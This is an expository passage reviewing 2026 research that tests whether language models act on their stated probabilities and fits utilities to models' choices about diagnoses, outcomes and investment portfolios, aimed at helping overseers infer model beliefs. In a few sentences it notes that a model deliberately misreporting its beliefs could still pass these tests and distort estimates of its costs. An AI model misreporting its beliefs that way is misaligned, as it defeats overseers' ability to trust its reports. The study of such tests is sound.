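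Yamin and colleagues don't assume that the model maximises expected utility exactly. They consider any agent that chooses its probability λ(a) of taking each action a so as to maximise

Σ λ(a)E[u(a)] − C(λ),

where E[u(a)] is the action's expected utility and C is a penalty that can take many forms. One such agent makes random errors, and another dislikes departing from a default policy. If an agent of this kind acts on the probability it states, its behaviour must meet two conditions:

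- Among cases with the same stated probability, its action gives no further information about whether the patient is ill.
- As the stated probability rises, it shifts towards actions that are relatively more valuable when the patient is ill.

Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 0.3 probability of being ill, and 30 of them are ill. It diagnoses illness in 40 patients, of whom 20 are ill, and rules it out in the other 60, of whom 10 are ill. The probabilities are accurate on average, but the model fails the first condition because its diagnoses contain information that the probabilities leave out.

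All 16 combinations of model and task failed this condition, though often by a small amount. Using the action as well as the stated probability reduced the squared error in predicting illness by an average of 15% for Llama-4 Scout and about 5% or 6% for each of the others. For DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the margin of error for the average reduction included zero. The second condition held strictly in nine combinations, and Llama-4 Scout clearly violated it on the fever task. In the other six, the data were consistent with the weaker requirement that the model never shift the wrong way.

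The researchers prove that the two conditions both hold if and only if some agent of roughly this kind could produce the same data while holding the stated probabilities as its beliefs. But they compare passing the tests to failing to refute the model's report. A sophisticated agent that deliberately misreported its beliefs could still pass.

The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein have proposed standards for attributing beliefs to language models. One standard, use, requires a belief to play a role in what the model does, and Yamin and colleagues see their decision tests as a way to apply it. Accuracy is separate from use, since people can sincerely hold false beliefs. Coherence is also separate, and Yamin and colleagues tested it by asking models for the probability of illness before and after revealing another fact about the patient. The first probability should equal the average of the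 later ones, weighted by how likely the model thinks each possible value of that fact is. The models typically broke this rule by much more than a statistical model trained on the true probabilities did, and those that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this one. An overseer could therefore find that a model acts on its stated probabilities even though they are inconsistent with one another.

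### Preferences that track the state

These tests don't require knowing the model's utilities, but they restrict what the utilities can depend on. Yamin and colleagues assume that the value of a diagnosis depends only on the diagnosis and on whether the patient is ill. Otherwise, one could explain any behaviour without referring to beliefs about illness, by supposing that the model values giving whatever diagnosis it gives in each case.

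They concede that an agent with beliefs about the state looks exactly like an agent whose preferences vary with the evidence in a way that correlates with the state. They choose to count whatever predicts the state as belief. Suppose the 40 patients in the example had an abnormal heart trace. The model may have thought them more likely to be ill without saying so. Or it may have thought all 100 patients equally likely to be ill, but cared more about missing an illness in those with abnormal traces. The researchers' intuitive explanation for a failure of the first condition, that the agent must "know more than they say", fits only the first of these possibilities.

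This is the same problem as reweighting, with the case description in place of the lamp. The model's stated probability would solve it if the overseer could trust that the model acted on that probability. In a follow-up study, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (May 2026), Yamin, Tang and colleagues make this assumption and treat the stated probability as the model's belief. They then use the model's diagnoses to estimate its disutilities for a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral. Only the ratios of these disutilities can be identified.

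Leaving deferral aside, a model should be indifferent between the two diagnoses when the probability p of illness satisfies

p × (cost of a missed illness) = (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm).

If an AI system switches from ruling illness out to diagnosing it when its stated probability of illness reaches 0.2, it must treat a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm. But if it states 0.2 when it is acting on a probability of 0.4, the true ratio is only 1.5. The February results give some reason to worry about such errors, although the researchers report that their estimates don't change significantly when they elicit the probabilities in other ways.

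The follow-up also checks whether belief and cost can be separated. The researchers give the model the correct probability for each case and estimate its costs again. If the new information changes only the model's beliefs, the estimated costs should stay roughly the same. In another test, they tell the model which costs to use. They conclude that many of the models are fairly consistent internally, but that all of them struggle to describe the costs that explain their decisions or to adopt the costs they are given.

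### Fitting utilities to paired answers

Other researchers ask models directly which of two things they prefer. In the best-known study, *Utility Engineering* (NeurIPS 2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and showed them in pairs to 23 models. They presented the two descriptions as observations about the state of the world and asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The model could answer only A or B. They asked each question 20 times, ten times with the descriptions in each order.

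They then gave each outcome x a normally distributed utility with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and looked for the values that best predicted the answers. In this model, the probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If both variances are 1, a model that chooses x 80% of the time has a utility gap of about 1.2, and one that chooses it 99% of the time has a gap of about 3.3. The sizes of the gaps therefore come from how consistently the model answers, whereas Savage's theorem derives them from preferences between acts.

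For GPT-4o, the fitted utilities predicted 92% of answers to held-out questions, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Preference cycles made up less than 1% of sampled triples for the largest models. The researchers also asked about lotteries with stated chances, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. The larger models' utilities for these lotteries were closer to the weighted averages that expected utility requires. But these lotteries cannot be used to infer a model's beliefs, because the prompt supplies the probabilities.

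The main question also doesn't control for beliefs. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that a model that thinks cancer has already been cured may assign little utility to observing that it has. Jeffrey's theory explains why. Suppose two models value a world with a cure at 100 and a world without one at 0. If a model assigns probability p to there being a cure, its status quo is worth 100p, so learning of a cure improves its position by 100(1 − p). If p is 0.01 for the first model and 0.9 for the second, the improvements are 99 and 10. An overseer who compared these figures might conclude that the second model cared much less about curing cancer, although both value a cure equally.

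By asking GPT-4o about different numbers of lives, the researchers calculated that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They found that the missing baseline caused little distortion in practice, and a difference this large would be hard to explain by beliefs alone. Still, the calculation assumes that, to the model, the descriptions differ only in the country.

### How the presentation changes the answer

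Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, use simpler options that leave less room for differences in belief. In their July 2026 study, each option is an investment portfolio with a stated expected return and standard deviation, and the model picks one by answering with a single letter. They tested twelve models, none of which reasoned before answering. For seven of these, they could read the internal scores (logits) that determine each letter's probability, and for the other five they relied mainly on repeated answers.

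The researchers assume that a model values a portfolio at μ − βR, where μ is its expected return, R is the square of its standard deviation plus the square of μ, and β measures aversion to risk. Every model had a positive β, with estimates from about 0.003 to 0.011. For example, a portfolio with an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20% has an R of 464, while one with an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 35% has an R of 1,369. A model prefers the first, safer portfolio if its β is above 4/905, or about 0.0044. The estimates therefore imply that GPT-4o, at 0.007, would choose the safer portfolio and Qwen 3 (14B), at 0.003, the riskier one.

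All twelve models gave a higher probability to any portfolio with a better return and less risk, and they changed their choices smoothly as the figures changed. Transitivity held in at least 95% of the relevant tests for every model except Claude 4.5 Haiku, which scored 86%.

The models did much worse when the researchers varied features that shouldn't matter. When both options were the same portfolio, an unbiased model would have chosen each letter half the time. Six of the twelve models scored below 0.01 on an index where 1 means no bias and 0 means the model always picks the same letter. Buchanan and Foster point out that this bias has no economic cost, since the portfolios are identical. But it is a serious problem for recovering beliefs, because Ramsey's method and Bolker's impartiality test both depend on finding options an agent is indifferent between. An overseer who presented such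 options in only one order might see a strong preference where there was none. She can correct for this as Buchanan and Foster did, by reversing the order and averaging the results, provided that position adds the same amount to the score each time.

Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both others also changed the odds between the original two. Scores on this test ranged from 0.12 for Gemma 4 to 0.92 for Llama 3.1 (8B). In a single comparison, a score of 0.12 would mean that the odds had changed by a factor of about 15. The researchers conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength isn't. This casts some doubt on utilities that use answer frequencies to measure how strongly a model prefers one option to another, such as those of Mazeika and colleagues. It also complicates the earlier test for regret, in which the overseer adds a guaranteed prize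 and watches for a reversal. She would first need to know how much adding an irrelevant option changes the model's choices.

In a final experiment, Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 (8B) to have a chosen degree of risk aversion, and its later choices matched the target closely. Models trained this way could help an overseer test her methods, since she would know what answer to expect.

### Whether preferred outcomes make models work harder

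If a model's answers express goals, we might expect it to work harder to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first fitted utilities to each model's paired answers, as Mazeika and colleagues had done, and these utilities predicted 94% of held-out answers on average. The outcomes were policy proposals and numbers of lives saved among people of different religions, people of different nationalities, and animals of different species.

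The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each task, the researchers compared an entry written for an outcome in the top third of the model's own ranking with one written for an outcome in the bottom third. Three language models judged which entry was better without seeing the promised outcomes.

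| Comparison | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong plea for effort against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

Across 8,400 pairs, the preferred outcome made no detectable difference to the quality of the models' writing. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement, whereas a plea for effort improved 25 of them, so the models could write better and the judges could notice. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent answers to paired questions aren't evidence that the preferred outcomes motivate a model.

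A null result like this has more than one explanation, because an incentive depends on belief as well as utility. If effort raises the model's chance of winning by d, and r is the probability it gives to the sponsor paying up, then effort is worth

d × r × [U(high) − U(low)]

more in the first condition than in the second. A model that took the competition to be fictional would have an r of zero and show no effect, however much it cared about the outcome. The harmful outcomes count against this explanation, since the same prompt format made models write worse when the sponsor's cause was, for example, one that training had probably taught them to avoid. But a model might react to harmful subject matter without believing that anyone would receive the money, so the result doesn't rule the explanation out.

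Evidence from other tasks is mixed. Zhou and Ackerman report that *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusal patterns, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Giving advice resembles answering a preference question much more than writing a better translation does. The results fit the earlier warning about using fitted utilities to predict choices between options of a different kind.

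### Which rankings and axioms the experiments covered

The table compares what each experiment asked of the models with what the representation theorems require.

| Study | Options | Held fixed or assumed | Result for the axioms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yamin and colleagues, February 2026 | Diagnoses | Same evidence for belief and decision; utility depends only on diagnosis and illness | No axiom of preference tested directly; stated beliefs failed as a full summary |
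| Yamin and colleagues, May 2026 | Diagnoses | Stated probability taken as belief | Partial consistency with a single set of costs |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Described outcomes and lotteries | Wording of the question; both orders used | Transitivity and expected utility held better in larger models |
| Buchanan and Foster | Portfolios | Stated returns and risks; both orders used | Transitivity and continuity mostly held; adding a worse option changed the odds |
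| Zhou and Ackerman | Described outcomes, later offered as prizes | Writing task and competition | Transitivity held; no effect on quality of work |

Completeness is harder to assess than it appears from the table. A model that must answer A or B will appear to have a preference for every pair, even if it has no view about some of them. Buchanan and Foster use "completeness" for a different quantity, the probability that the model answers with one of the permitted letters.

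None of these studies has a model rank conditionals, or rank whole policies as the theorem about prompts and responses requires. None tests impartiality, or Savage's requirement that which event an agent prefers to stake a prize on not depend on the prize. Mazeika and colleagues come closest to having models rank disjunctions. Some of their questions concern an uncertain event, such as an election, without stating the chances. Such an event is in effect a disjunction of its possible results. They found that larger models gave these events values closer to the weighted average of the values of the results. But they measured the average size of the error, and didn't check Bolker's axiom that each disjunction must rank between its parts.

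*Do LLMs have stable preferences* has models choose between another kind of compound option, two sequences of tasks, such as one task followed by another. A sequence is a conjunction in which both tasks definitely occur, so ranking sequences could show whether the value of one task depends on another, but not how likely the model thinks anything is.

An overseer could test averaging with the existing outcomes. She might ask a model to compare the news that it will receive a kayak, the news that it will receive a horse, and the news that it will receive one of the two. She would have to word the last option carefully, because the model could read "a kayak or a horse" as an offer to choose, which may be better than either gift alone. To test impartiality, she could find two outcomes that the model ranks equally and combine each with several others in the same way.

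### Whether a text answer is a choice

The rankings needed for Bolker's and Bradley's theorems would have to come largely from answers in words. There is a reasonable case for treating these answers as choices, because text is the main way a language model acts, and when someone asks it for a diagnosis or a portfolio, its answer is its decision. Mazeika and colleagues add that the answers are consistent with one another across hundreds of separate questions, which random replies wouldn't be. They also found that a simple statistical model could predict larger models' fitted utilities from their internal activity. When they asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

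Buchanan and Foster prove that the usual way of sampling a word from a language model is mathematically equivalent to a standard economic model of choice, in which the agent picks the option with the highest utility plus random noise. But this holds for every word a language model produces. If it completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", then "Paris" would have the highest utility under this model of choice. Buchanan and Foster recognise that the equivalence alone doesn't make a language model's scores for words preferences, so they test the axioms separately.

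One objection to these inferences is that nothing usually depends on the model's answer. Mazeika and colleagues classify their own method as eliciting stated preferences. In Wallis's procedure, the person receives one of the things he has ranked, but a model asked whether it would prefer a kayak or lower global poverty receives neither. *Do LLMs have stable preferences* also warns that the answers could come from algorithms that have nothing to do with preferences as we understand them.

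Coherence doesn't answer this objection, because a model could give coherent answers on someone else's behalf. Mazeika and colleagues used Llama 3.3 (70B) to simulate the policy preferences of politicians, including Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump, and calculated utilities for each. Nobody would attribute all these utilities to Llama. Its ordinary answers might likewise describe the preferences it has learned to associate with a helpful assistant. The distinction might not matter much to an overseer if the model also acted as that assistant in other settings, but Zhou and Ackerman's experiment is evidence that the answers don't carry over to other settings so easily.

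An experiment can make a model's answer more like a choice by giving the answer consequences. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models 1,500 pairs of tasks and told them to pick one task from each pair and do it. The researchers stopped each model after it announced its choice, before it started the task. The model had reason to expect to have to do the task it picked, so its answer was closer to Savage's idea of a decision than a preference between two described worlds is.

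How much it matters whether a model's answers count as choices depends on which theory the overseer wants to use. Jeffrey's and Bradley's theories concern attitudes to news, so a sincere answer would be enough for them, but Savage's is usually understood as being about decisions. The diagnosis and portfolio answers seem the easiest to treat as choices, since a model would give the same sort of answer if someone relied on it for the real decision. An answer about which world the model would prefer is better treated as testimony, which the overseer has to check against what the model does elsewhere.
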